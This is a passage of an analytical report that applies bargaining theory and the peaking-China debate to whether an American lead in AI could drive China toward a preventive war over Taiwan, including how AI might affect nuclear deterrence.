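Suppose again that war reduces each side's payoff by 1 and that Beijing's chance of winning falls by 0.45, but now in five equal annual steps of 0.09. Each step is well below the threshold of 0.27. Washington could let Beijing have the whole stake for five years and still do well by demanding better terms afterwards, when Washington's position would be strongest. Peace would then be worth up to 4.98 to Beijing, compared with 4 for war. When the whole fall came in one year, peace was worth at most 2.35.

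*Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (Colin Krainin, 2017) shows that slow shifts in power can also cause war if they go on for long enough. This happens in the five-step example if war does little enough damage. Suppose each side loses only 0.25 from fighting. The threshold for a single year is then about 0.11, so a step of 0.09 is still too small to cause war by itself. But Washington can wait four years and then fight, which is worth 5.48 to it today. That leaves Beijing at most 4.52 from peace, while attacking now is worth 4.75. Beijing would therefore attack because of the total decline it expects over the four years.

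A cost of 0.25 is 2.5 per cent of the value of controlling Taiwan's future for ever, and few people expect the cost of a war between nuclear powers to be that low. At costs of 1, the same slow decline still allows peace. Krainin's result is a reason not to judge the danger one year at a time, but it does not make a slow American gain as dangerous as a sudden one.

### Giving up some of the new power

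One objection is that a rising state could give up some of its future strength if it knows that strength may provoke an attack. Fearon raised this possibility himself, and Thomas Chadefaux turned it into a theorem in *Bargaining over power* (2011). In his basic model, two states bargain over two periods, and each knows the other's strength. A large shift in power leads to war if they can bargain only over territory, but they never fight if they can also trade the means of fighting, however large or fast the shift would have been.

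States have made bargains of this sort. In the eighteenth century the French minister Choiseul limited the rebuilding of France's navy to about two-thirds of Britain's strength to avoid provoking a preventive attack. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 the United States scrapped warships, some of them unfinished, although it could have outbuilt everyone else. Chadefaux suspects that such restraint is more common than the record shows, because a state that expects new weapons to alarm its rivals may quietly decide not to build them.

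He also explains when the theorem fails, and several of the exceptions could apply to AI. States cannot easily hand over knowledge or skill. They also cannot always reduce their power by just the right amount, and a state that gives up too much becomes the one that needs reassurance. Chadefaux thinks intangible strengths are less of an obstacle than they seem, because they mostly work in combination with material ones. In AI the material part is compute, which the United States could in principle limit or share, but the two governments would have to agree on that and be able to check it.

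A harder problem is that the sources of power may also be sources of wealth. Chadefaux doubts that China would slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours. The United States would face a similar choice over AI, because the same data centres can serve businesses and the armed forces. He shows that when power and wealth have the same sources, bargaining can break down if the two sides value the future differently. A patient declining state needs large concessions now, which an impatient rising state will not make. Autocracies may be more patient than democracies, so he suggests that the most dangerous pairing is a declining autocracy and a rising democracy. China and the United States would fit that description if AI shifted power towards Washington. But he has not tested the idea, and says it would be hard to test because nobody can observe how much governments value the future.

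A state that weakens itself to satisfy one rival also weakens itself against the rest, so American planners might worry that AI limits meant to reassure Beijing would leave the US weaker against Russia. Concessions can also be dangerous for the leaders who make them. After Prime Minister Hamaguchi of Japan signed a naval agreement in 1930, which the army and many right-wing politicians saw as treason, an assassin tried to kill him. A later American president could also reverse an earlier one's promises.

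Chadefaux's theorem still implies that a large and fast American gain would not be enough to make war rational. Washington would also have to be unable or unwilling to give up enough of the gain in a way that Beijing could see and a later president could not quickly undo.

### Divided leaders, risk and an island that may not divide

The inequality treats each country as one person who weighs costs and benefits, but leaders may not bear the costs of a war themselves. Fearon accepts that this can cause wars and leaves it out only to keep his argument clear. If soldiers and exporters suffered most of the losses, Beijing's leaders might act as if c_B were small. But a failed invasion could remove them from power, which would make c_B very large for them. Powell adds that rival factions inside a state may start a war that a united government would avoid, because they cannot trust each other to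 share power afterwards.

The inequality also assumes that leaders are neutral about risk, so that a 50 per cent chance of the whole stake is worth half the stake to them. A cautious leader would value the gamble at less and would need a larger shift before attacking. A leader who saw only losses ahead might value it at more and attack over a smaller shift, as Japan's leaders arguably did in 1941. Fearon thought that a strong enough taste for risk could leave no deal that both sides preferred to war. Powell disagrees, because even a leader who likes risk would prefer the same odds without the damage of a war.

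Powell makes a similar reply to the claim that some things cannot be divided. Many people in China would say this of Taiwan, since sovereignty over the island belongs either to China or to someone else. Powell argues that a war over an indivisible prize is in effect a destructive lottery, so both sides would do better to draw lots with the same odds. The loser of a draw over Taiwan would probably refuse to accept the result, but that is a commitment problem, so indivisibility is not a separate cause of war.

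This is logically correct but offers little practical reassurance. Beijing and Washington can divide influence over Taiwan, but if either stops accepting partial influence, they have no lottery to fall back on. Washington then could not offer the compensation that the best peace requires, and a smaller shift in power would be enough for war.

Taiwan raises another problem, because controlling it would change the balance of power. Fearon gives the example of Finland, which in 1939 refused Stalin's demand for some small islands near Leningrad, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more. The two countries went to war. Washington could have the same worry about Taiwan, which has advanced chip factories and harbours that open onto the Pacific. If it let Beijing gain control as compensation for an American lead in AI, it would also strengthen China for the next dispute. Fearon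 adds that this problem leads to war only if even the smallest possible concession would change the balance sharply. Many concessions over Taiwan, such as a smaller arms package, would not.

### The same argument applied to the AI race

In 2025 Oscar Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, used Fearon's theory to argue that the race to superintelligence carries a significant risk of what he calls pre-emptive war. This report would class it as preventive, since no American attack would be imminent. He argues that other countries ordinarily trade and cooperate less with a state that breaks a treaty, but that a state with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore them. He thinks a country that developed superintelligence alone would have a more than 50 per cent chance of gaining such an advantage. Rivals could live with another country's superintelligence if that country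 could guarantee not to abuse it, but he does not see how it could do so today.

Readers disputed the estimate. One who had looked into the question put the chance below 10 per cent, mainly because destroying a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons is very hard. Another expected the technology to appear mostly as a harmless commercial product and to enter military use gradually, as computers did. If so, Beijing might never see a single sudden shift that it had to prevent.

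Delaney explains well why promises would fail, but for war to be rational, Beijing's expected loss must also be large compared with the cost of fighting. In the extreme case of the worked example, AI lets the United States win next year with certainty and at no cost. Peace then gives Beijing at most one last year of the stake, worth 1, while war now is worth 5 − c_B. Beijing therefore attacks if its war costs are below 4, or 40 per cent of the value of permanent control. A conventional war might cost less than that, but a nuclear one would almost certainly cost far more. If Beijing also feared for its government's survival, it would have more at stake than Taiwan and would tolerate higher costs, but only if a war over Taiwan could remove that danger.

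Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, explain why ordinary reassurance might not work in such a case. An aggressive American government could behave well until it had the advantage and then break its word, because it would gain far more than it lost in reputation. Even a well-intentioned government might change once it had that much power, or lose office to one with worse intentions. They think the problem becomes easier if Beijing is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, or whether Washington would abuse it. Reassurance would then only have to reduce Beijing's fear enough that war would not be worth the risk.

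One of Delaney's remedies is for each side to learn more about the other's AI. This helps if the danger comes from miscalculation, but it may do nothing for a commitment problem, and he concedes that a country might become more alarmed by what it learned. Powell gives the historical parallel of the British government in 1939, which became surer of what Hitler wanted, and more willing to fight him, after Germany occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. Delaney's other remedies, including better lie detection for leaders who sign treaties and AI systems that refuse to help their own country subjugate others, would address commitment directly.

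The argument also assumes that war settles the dispute for good. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) criticize models of the commitment problem as incomplete, because a theory of why wars start should also explain how fighting removes the cause. When Israel bombed Osirak, it destroyed the reactor it feared, but China could win a war over Taiwan and still face an American lead in AI. Washington could then use that lead to reopen the settlement. In that case p/(1−δ) overstates what victory is worth to Beijing, because China might hold the island for only a few years.

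## Whether China is already past its peak, and what AI adds

The worked example assumed that Beijing's chance of winning is about to fall. For forty years that chance has risen, because China has grown faster than the United States and built much stronger armed forces. A Chinese government that expects this to continue has no preventive motive. The American historian Hal Brands and the American political scientist Michael Beckley argued in their book *Danger Zone* (2022) that China's rise is ending for reasons that have nothing to do with AI.

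### The argument for a Chinese peak

Brands and Beckley set out the thesis in *China Is a Declining Power—and That's the Problem* (2021), a year before the book. The thesis has four premises.

China's official growth rate fell from 14 per cent in 2007 to 6 per cent in 2019, and Brands and Beckley think the true rate was closer to 2 per cent. They cite an estimate that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, fell by 1.3 per cent a year between 2008 and 2019. Debt passed 300 per cent of GDP over the same period. They say every country that has built up debt or lost productivity at nearly this pace has then had at least a decade of almost no growth.

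China's workforce is shrinking. During its boom, China had ten working-age adults for every person aged 65 or over, about twice the usual ratio in large economies. Brands and Beckley expect China to lose 200 million working-age adults and gain 200 million elderly people between 2020 and 2050. Spending on health care and pensions would have to rise from 10 to 30 per cent of GDP.

Rivals are aligning against China, partly in reaction to its behaviour. Brands and Beckley point to Japan's rearmament, Australia's plan to buy nuclear-powered submarines, India's troops on the Himalayan border and American restrictions on technology.

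These three premises imply only that China will end up weaker than it hoped. The fourth premise is that great powers become more aggressive when a long rise stalls, because the rise gave them the means to use force and they expect their position to get worse. Brands and Beckley expect the military balance over Taiwan to move further towards China in the late 2020s, as the Pentagon retires old ships and aircraft, and to move back once Washington and Taipei have finished rebuilding their forces.

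For preventive war, this military timetable matters more than the demographic forecast. Losing 200 million workers over thirty years is a loss of less than 1 per cent of the workforce each year, which would hardly change Beijing's chance of taking Taiwan from one year to the next. In the worked example, with war costs of 1, that chance had to fall by 27 percentage points in a single year to rule out a deal. New missiles and submarines could plausibly change Beijing's chance much faster than ageing could.

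### The historical cases

Brands and Beckley's main examples are Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941. For Japan, they put more weight on economics than most accounts of the oil embargo do. Japanese growth fell from 6.1 per cent a year between 1904 and 1919 to 1.8 per cent in the 1920s, then the Depression closed Japan's export markets. The army took Manchuria in 1931 and invaded the rest of China in 1937, which eventually made enemies of every other power in the region.

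*The Peril of Peaking Powers* (Beckley, 2023) extended the argument to the past 150 years. Beckley's *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* defines a peaking power as a country whose economy grows at least 3.5 per cent a year for a decade, then at least 50 per cent more slowly on average over the next decade. He finds nearly a dozen cases, and none of the countries quietly accepted slower growth. The United States annexed overseas territory and built a large navy after its boom faltered in the late nineteenth century. Tsarist Russia sent about 170,000 troops to occupy Manchuria and parts of Korea. France intervened militarily in Africa a dozen times in the two decades after its post-war boom ended, and Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 after several years of stagnation.

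The cases varied greatly in violence. After its post-war boom ended in the 1970s, Japan expanded mainly by lending and investing abroad, although it also bought ships and aircraft. Beckley finds that the countries that turned to conquest or military coercion had state-dominated economies and were losing access to foreign markets. China has a state-dominated economy, and he thinks foreign markets are closing to it.

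But much of this expansion was not preventive war. France was not trying to stop a rival from overtaking it when it sent troops to Africa, and Russia wanted markets, raw materials and ice-free ports in Manchuria. An economic motive also fits Taiwan poorly, because China would probably lose many of its export markets if it invaded. Germany in 1914 is better evidence for a preventive motive, but its economy was still growing, and Brands and Beckley themselves attribute its fear mainly to encirclement and the military balance. Beckley's cases therefore give more reason to expect a slowing China to be assertive than to start a war before its opportunity passes.

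### China's position in 2025 and 2026

China reported growth of about 5 per cent in 2025, against roughly 2 per cent in the United States, and set a target of 4.5 to 5 per cent for 2026, its lowest in decades. Rhodium Group, a research firm that distrusts the official data, put China's 2025 growth at 2.5 to 3 per cent. Whether China passes Beckley's test depends on which figures are right. On the official figures, growth averaged about 10 per cent a year in the decade to 2014 and a little under 6 per cent in the decade to 2024, a fall of just over 40 per cent, which is short of the 50 per cent he requires. If the sceptics are right about recent years, the fall is well over 50 per cent and China passes.

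Relative GDP supports Brands and Beckley better. When their book came out, forecasters still expected China to close a gap of about $5 trillion with the United States by the mid-2030s, according to The American Conservative's *The Defining Decade*. The gap was about $11 trillion in 2025. At market exchange rates, China's economy fell from roughly three-quarters the size of America's in 2021 to a little under two-thirds. Real output grew faster in China, so most of that fall came from a strong dollar, American inflation and falling Chinese prices. Adjusted for what money buys in each country, China's economy is already about 30 per cent larger than America's. The adjusted figures are a better measure of what China can pay its own soldiers and shipyards to produce, while market rates better measure what it can buy abroad.

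China's population fell for the fourth year running in 2025, to about 1.4 billion. The number of people aged 16 to 59 fell by over 6 million, to roughly 850 million, although the government has begun to raise the retirement age. *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (2026) gives projections in which China's population falls by 55 per cent by 2100, to 639 million, while America's grows by 22 per cent, to 421 million. The American increase depends on immigration, which a future government could restrict.

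Economists disagree about whether Chinese productivity is falling. A World Bank team estimated that total factor productivity rose by 0.7 per cent a year between 2009 and 2018, while the estimate Brands and Beckley use shows it falling. If official growth figures are even roughly right, output per worker is still rising quickly, but much of the increase comes from heavy investment.

China's military spending shows no sign of peaking. Beijing raised its announced defence budget by 7.2 per cent in 2025 and by about 7 per cent in 2026, faster than the economy grew. Outside estimates, which include spending the announced budget leaves out, put the total at about a third of US spending.

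As for the premise about rivals, the coalition against China looks less solid than it did in 2022. Japan and Australia are still arming, but Trump has treated weapons for Taiwan as something to bargain over with Beijing.

### The critics, and what Brands and Beckley can answer

Oriana Skylar Mastro, a specialist on the Chinese military, and the economist Derek Scissors replied to this thesis in *China Hasn't Reached the Peak of Its Power* (Foreign Affairs, 2022). They accept that China's economy will eventually decline, but expect the decline to be gradual. China's labour force had probably been shrinking for a decade, yet China had still outgrown the United States. Its debt was 263 per cent of GDP in 2019, close to the American figure of 255 per cent.

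Their case rests more on the armed forces. China had never spent more than 1.9 per cent of GDP on defence, so it could spend more even if growth stalled, and any cuts would take years to weaken the military. Mastro and Scissors expected China to have a fleet of 450 to 500 ships within ten years, whereas the US Navy would not reach that size until 2045. They concluded that China would be stronger militarily in 2035 than in 2022, and did not need to act soon.

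They also searched the writings of Chinese officials and strategists for the belief that China's window is closing. They found no sign of it in a computer analysis of political and military texts, and no authoritative military publication considered the argument that China must take Taiwan soon or lose the chance. Xi has said publicly that time and momentum are on China's side. The Communist Party would be unlikely to publish the opposite view, so its absence from these texts is limited evidence. But it is still some evidence, because Chinese commentators do debate other sensitive subjects, such as whether peaceful unification is working. Evan Medeiros wrote in Foreign Affairs in 2024 that leaders probably would not recognize a peak until years after it had passed. If so, China might already be too weak to strike by the time Beijing recognized its decline.

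Neither argument implies that Taiwan is safe. Mastro and Scissors think Xi may attack opportunistically once he is confident that his forces are ready. They expect a confident China to be more willing to back down if the fighting went badly, because it could try again later.

Other critics dispute the historical evidence. A review in Responsible Statecraft, *What if China is not rising, making it more dangerous?* (2022), objected that Brands and Beckley chose one of many explanations for why war broke out in 1914 and 1941. Several of the others have little to do with fear of decline. The political scientists Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent studied 16 cases of relative decline since 1870 and found that aggressive responses were the exception. But Britain is the declining power in six of those cases, as Defense One (2018) pointed out, so the finding may mostly reflect British behavior.

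Beckley later answers part of this in *The Dangers of Peak China*, where he says he examined every fast-growing great power that went through a long slowdown in the past 150 years, not only the cases that suited him. He also separates peaking powers, which have slowed without losing their strength, from declining powers, which often have to cut their commitments to stay solvent. On this view, MacDonald and Parent's peaceful cases belong to a different category from peaking powers. To show that China is following the pattern, he cites official documents and statements by senior figures, which suggest that it expanded abroad partly because of economic trouble.

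Covering every case does not show what caused each one, and a dozen cases are too few to separate the effect of slow growth from the effects of dictatorship, closed markets or ambition. The thesis is also hard to use for predicting preventive war, because peaking is different from declining. A power whose rise has merely slowed is still gaining on its rival and has some reason to wait, so it must expect an actual decline before it has a preventive motive to attack.

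Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that China's long-run economic prospects are worse than its leaders once hoped, but that its forces near Taiwan are still improving and its leaders do not talk or budget as if they expect China's position to weaken soon. Something other than these economic and military trends would have to convince them that it will.

### How AGI would become national power

In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, concentrates on the possibility that China gets artificial general intelligence (AGI) first and on what Washington might then do, but the mechanisms he describes apply equally to an American lead. His central claim is that getting AGI first would not by itself make a country supreme, because the country would still have to turn the technology into economic growth, political influence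 and military strength.

According to the summary in Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026), Stokes identifies five ways AGI could change the balance between the two countries: faster growth and production, more influence over information worldwide, new military capabilities, the danger of losing control of AI systems, and wider political consequences.

AI's possible effects would change Beijing's motive in different ways. New American military capabilities could directly lower China's chance of taking Taiwan. Faster American growth would lower it only after the United States had spent the money on weapons and trained people to use them. American influence over information might alarm the Communist Party more than either, if the party thought the aim was to turn Chinese citizens against it, but conquering Taiwan would not protect the party from that. A loss of control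 over AI could harm the leading country first, so it might give Beijing a reason to let Washington take the risk.

Growth is the easiest of the five to quantify. This table uses invented growth rates, starts with a Chinese economy 64 per cent of the size of the American one, and holds prices and exchange rates constant.

| Effect of AI | US growth a year | Chinese growth a year | China's relative GDP after 5 years | After 10 years |
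|---|---|---|---|---|
| No difference to the trend | 2% | 4% | 71% | 78% |
| The United States pulls ahead | 6% | 4% | 58% | 53% |
| American growth explodes | 15% | 4% | 39% | 23% |
| China deploys AI faster | 3% | 6% | 74% | 85% |

If AI tripled American growth, to 6 per cent, and did nothing for China, China's GDP as a share of America's would fall by only 6 percentage points in five years. That would be a serious loss for a country that had hoped to overtake the United States, but it would be slow enough to give Beijing time to adapt and bargain. American growth of 15 per cent a year would leave much less time, but no large modern economy has grown nearly that fast while at the technological frontier.

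### AI as an accelerant of decline

AI would strengthen the preventive motive most clearly if American growth and weapons production both pulled away from China's. This would cause the large and fairly sudden fall in China's relative power that the peaking-China thesis lacks. Bauschard (2026) warns in *The Race to What?* that an overwhelming American lead could look to China "like a closing window". He cites a March 2025 FP Analytics report that raised the possibility of Beijing moving against Taiwan if it believed American companies were close to AGI.

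But Bauschard also doubts that better models lead so directly to military dominance. A drone needs minerals, factories, energy, engineers and a unit that knows how to use it, and a country can lead in one kind of AI while trailing in another. The United States may be particularly slow to turn better models into military power. Beckley, who is generally confident about American strength, told Tufts Now (2026) that the country has difficulty turning its latent advantages into "mobilized hard assets on the ground". If so, an American software breakthrough would give Beijing warning of a decline still some years away.

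AGI might shorten the delay by helping to design and run factories, which is why forecasts of an intelligence explosion matter here. Unless physical production speeds up, the United States could have far better AI and still need most of a decade to replace its ships.

### AI as a substitute for missing workers

AI could also ease China's demographic problem. A country with fewer workers can keep output growing if machines do more of the work, and China is well placed to install them. It accounted for 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, and it adds more electricity capacity each year than the rest of the world combined. The article argues that the economic gains will go mainly to the country that spreads AI through its industries, which may not be the one that builds the best model first.

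Chinese policy leans in this direction. Stokes does not think China is pursuing AGI as a formal national goal, though its current five-year plan mentions exploring paths towards it. Much of the investment goes into robotics and "embodied AI", meaning AI that acts in the physical world. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this partly to the constraints on Chinese companies and partly to Beijing's priorities.

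If AI deployment kept China growing faster than the United States, the preventive motive would weaken or disappear. Beijing could expect to be richer and better armed in 2035, and each year of peace would help it. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), a simulation of the two economies, found clear potential for Chinese growth to accelerate when AI works as an independent producer. The results depend heavily on the simulation's assumptions about each country, so they show that a Chinese gain is possible but provide little evidence of how likely it is.

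China also does not have a general shortage of workers yet. China Leadership Monitor's *Organizing American Policy Around “Peak China” is a Bad Bet* notes that youth unemployment is high. Automation could make that worse in the short run, even if it helps when the workforce is much smaller. It also does not add buyers for the flats and consumer goods that Chinese companies already struggle to sell.

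Moderate progress in AI could relieve China's demographic problem, because robots that do jobs such as welding and parcel sorting benefit countries with factories to put them in. AGI could replace that problem with a disadvantage in compute. If AI systems could do most cognitive work, a country's effective workforce would depend on how many copies it could run, and so on compute, where the United States is ahead. Bauschard cites estimates that the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China. American export controls would make this disadvantage harder for Beijing to fix.

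### When AI leaves the trend alone

AI may also raise output in both countries by similar amounts, or spread so slowly that older trends matter more for years. The United States might invent more while China deploys more, leaving their relative strength about the same. Beijing's motive for striking first would then depend on whether Brands and Beckley or their critics are right, and mainly on whether the military balance near Taiwan moves back towards the United States in the 2030s. Ageing and debt would matter too, but they would change the odds in a war so slowly that the two governments would have many chances to renegotiate.

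China's economy could also keep growing relative to America's while its chance of taking Taiwan falls. Chinese factories might use AI well enough to sustain that growth, while American forces use it to find and sink ships crossing the strait. That worsening military position would be close to the kind of decline that Fravel found before several of China's past uses of force. Better economic prospects would give Beijing more to lose from a war without restoring its chance of winning.

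Chinese leaders' beliefs about their country's future would also affect how they interpret an American lead in AI. If they thought time was otherwise on their side, they could treat the lead as a setback and try to catch up. If they privately agreed with Brands and Beckley, they would expect to have fewer workers, heavier debts and less access to foreign technology while trying to catch up, and they would have more reason to fear that the lead was permanent.

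## How large the shift would have to be

Warnings that an American lead in AI could push China into a war over Taiwan usually rest on one of two fears. The first is that the lead might become so large that the Chinese state could no longer protect itself, which would endanger everything China's leaders have. The second is of a smaller shift that might make American and Taiwanese forces good enough to defeat an invasion of the island, which would deprive China's leaders of one military option.

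### Two shifts and two stakes

The worked example covers only the loss of Taiwan. It assumes that Beijing has an even chance of winning today and that war costs each side 1, which puts the threshold for war at a 27-percentage-point fall in that chance within a year. If Beijing starts with less than a 29 per cent chance, a deal would still be possible at the same war costs even if it lost that chance entirely. This minimum starting chance would be 20 per cent if a stronger Washington kept the whole bargaining surplus.

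The stakes are much larger if the state's survival is also threatened. Suppose China's leaders value survival at 100, ten times as much as Taiwan. A 10 per cent chance that a dominant United States would one day overthrow them is then an expected loss of 10, which could justify accepting far greater losses in a war than Taiwan alone would. But a 10 per cent chance that the war led to a nuclear exchange that destroyed the Chinese state would also be an expected loss of 10. However highly the leaders value survival, fighting for it makes sense only if war lowers the overall risk to the state.

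*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a similar distinction. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals without upsetting nuclear deterrence, while a "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance and let the state do as it liked with them. The first category is broader than the loss of Taiwan because it includes a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. But China could threaten nuclear retaliation for an attack on that scale as long as its nuclear forces still worked. Which of the two shifts Beijing faces therefore depends mostly on whether AI could defeat those forces.

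### The case for a decisive advantage

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the US-led coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost 3,000 or more. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to supply billions of automated scientists and engineers, enough to complete decades of military research in a few years.

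Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the Gulf War is better evidence that AI could protect Taiwan than that it could threaten the Chinese state. Aschenbrenner argues that the advantage would extend to nuclear forces. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, mouse-sized drones would sabotage them, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He only sketches these possibilities and admits that nobody knows what might slow them down.

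In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) describes what it would take to disarm a nuclear power. The attacker has to stop it from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos, and shoot down any missiles that survive. The attacker's leaders also have to overcome their own reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks cost, rather than physical limits, has prevented this so far, and that AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s.

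Pimpale supports the forecast with the financial accounts of two American rocket companies. Research and administration, which AI might largely automate, make up roughly 50 to 70 per cent of their spending. Eliminating all of that spending would make rockets only two or three times cheaper, so a tenfold saving requires much cheaper parts and assembly as well. He expects those savings because much of a part's price also covers research and testing. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand.

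### Finding every submarine and launcher

James Fearon, whose 1995 article introduced the commitment problem, takes the opposite view in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that a state with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 per cent of the American population and a tiny economy, but its arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion. Even if AI made the United States enormously richer, the country could not invade China unless it could also destroy China's nuclear forces in one attack or defend against them almost perfectly.

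Submarines are the hardest target. Pimpale proposes satellites that detect their wakes by radar, which works in some conditions, or the submarines themselves by laser, which works down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then have to follow each submarine. As an illustration rather than a forecast, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine in the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* that AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030, which would bring a century of progress by 2040. But Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that physics limits how much of a submarine's noise gets through churning seawater, however good the analysis.

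Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that China could also station its submarines in Lake Qinghai, deep inside the country. The lake is only about 30 metres deep, so lasers might still find the submarines, but American ships and underwater drones could not follow them there.

On land, China could use decoys, bury spare weapons and move its launchers unpredictably. If a coin toss decides where a launcher goes next, no computer can predict where that will be. An attacker would have to find all the real launchers and destroy them at nearly the same moment, using thousands of sensors, missiles and pieces of software that must all work.

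The Pentagon put China's stockpile at a little over 600 warheads in 2024. An attack that destroyed 99 per cent of them would leave six, enough to destroy several American cities. Destroying the whole arsenal would also require an extremely high chance of success against each target. If the United States had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and the chances were independent, there would still be a 63 per cent chance that at least one survived.

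No one could rehearse the attack against the real target, either. Fearon does not see how even a superintelligent system could estimate the odds of a unique operation with so many steps, so a president would have to trust a simulation. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, similarly said that AI may improve a first strike's chances of success but that near-certainty will remain extremely hard to reach.

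They think a cyberattack on the systems that carry launch orders is perhaps the most plausible way to prevent retaliation. In response, Fearon suggests cutting those systems off from other networks and using printed tables of random codes for messages that must go by radio. He adds that a cyberattack would probably disable China's forces only temporarily, so the United States would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before those forces recovered.

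### Whether better computers would solve the problem

RAND researcher Edward Geist goes further in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, arguing that parts of the problem may be too hard for any computer. As Herbert Lin explains in a 2025 review of the book, a set of sensor readings usually fits many possible arrangements of submarines and launchers. More readings rule out some of the wrong arrangements, but the work of combining the readings can grow faster than the available computing power, so the answer may come too late to be useful in a war.

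Lin points out that this argument has limits. The mathematics covers the worst case, and real battlefields may usually be easier. Computers can also often find a nearly optimal answer much faster than the best one. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, objects more generally that such arguments ignore extra resources and the large returns that a small advantage in intelligence can bring. These objections make it risky for Beijing to rely on the mathematics for its safety. Still, a nearly optimal answer is more useful for hunting an invasion fleet than for disarming a nuclear power, because missing a few transport ships may not matter, but a single missed missile submarine could destroy several cities.

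Geist's point about deception would hold even if computing power were unlimited. China could feed American sensors false information, and the United States would need knowledge from outside those readings to decide which ones to distrust. An article in War on the Rocks describes "fog of war machines", AI systems that plan deceptions automatically. They might add signs of forgery to genuine radio traffic so that the enemy never gets a clean sample for comparison. Hendrycks and colleagues list such machines among the weapons that could erode deterrence, but a country could also use one to hide its launchers. It could test its tricks against its own forces, which its enemy cannot do.

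### Missile defence and bombs without missiles

If some missiles survived, the United States would have to shoot them down. Pimpale thinks AI could make this affordable. In his example, an interceptor costs $10 million and an enemy missile costs $1 million, so the defender loses any spending race. The attacker would lose instead if the interceptor's price fell a hundredfold, to $100,000. But he forecasts only a tenfold saving, which would make the interceptor cost as much as the missile, and China could add decoys for much less.

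Fearon thinks a perfect defence would be even harder to achieve than a disarming strike. China could use missiles that change course unpredictably, and launch enough of them to overwhelm the defence. Even if every interceptor worked, China could smuggle small nuclear devices into American cities among ordinary contraband, or release underwater drones near ports. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defence.

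Someone could reply that a superintelligence would also detect the smuggling, or would brainwash the officers in charge. Fearon admits he has no answer to mind control. But he adds that if we assume AI can do anything physics allows, no policy could protect against it, and a country could not safely give such power to its own leaders either. His argument is strong for weapons that anyone can currently describe, but weaker for those nobody has thought of.

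### How much doubt would frighten Beijing

Beijing might become afraid well before the United States could reliably disarm it. An American president would need to be nearly certain of success before attacking, because even a 10 per cent chance of failure would risk the loss of several American cities. Chinese leaders want to be nearly certain that the president will never try, so a 10 per cent chance of losing their whole arsenal might be enough to alarm them.

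In another chapter of the 2025 collection, Karl Mueller argues that fear of a disarming strike could motivate preventive action even if such a strike is a fantasy. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports a similar worry from RAND workshops, where experts said that better analysis and more sensors could convince countries that their nuclear forces were vulnerable. RAND's researchers noted, in an announcement that ScienceBlog republished, that even if the United States wanted a first-strike capability only as leverage, a rival could not be sure of that.

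In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney personally estimates a chance of about 70 per cent that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States developed superintelligence. He has doubts because dozens of Chinese warheads might survive an attack, which could preserve nuclear deterrence. He also distinguishes a decisive advantage, with which Washington could defeat China but might lose cities, from an overwhelming one, with which it would get its way with negligible harm to itself. If the advantage were only decisive, Washington might reasonably choose not to try.

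A frightened Beijing could also respond in other ways. It could build more missiles and prepare to launch them on warning. Goldstein and Salib suggest that nuclear states might let more officers order a launch, or build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone regularly stops them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* likewise concludes that states with less confidence in their ability to retaliate are more likely to use AI in dangerous ways. These measures would raise the risk of an accidental nuclear war. But they would restore the threat of retaliation without an invasion of Taiwan, which makes them an alternative to preventive war.

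Pimpale thinks building more weapons would work only for a while, because each new Chinese silo might cost more than the American weapons needed to defeat it. If Chinese leaders accepted that forecast, a large arsenal today would not reassure them about the 2030s.

### Crises as auctions in risk

In Fearon's account, great powers with nuclear weapons can still come into conflict. He compares war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A side losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, and a weaker state may win if it cares more about the dispute. He lists Taiwan among the disputes where both sides might bid high.

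An American lead in AI would make the United States better at fighting without making its people any more willing to lose Los Angeles over Taiwan. As long as China could still destroy American cities, c_U, Washington's cost of war in the worked example, would stay high even after the shift, making a deal easier to reach.

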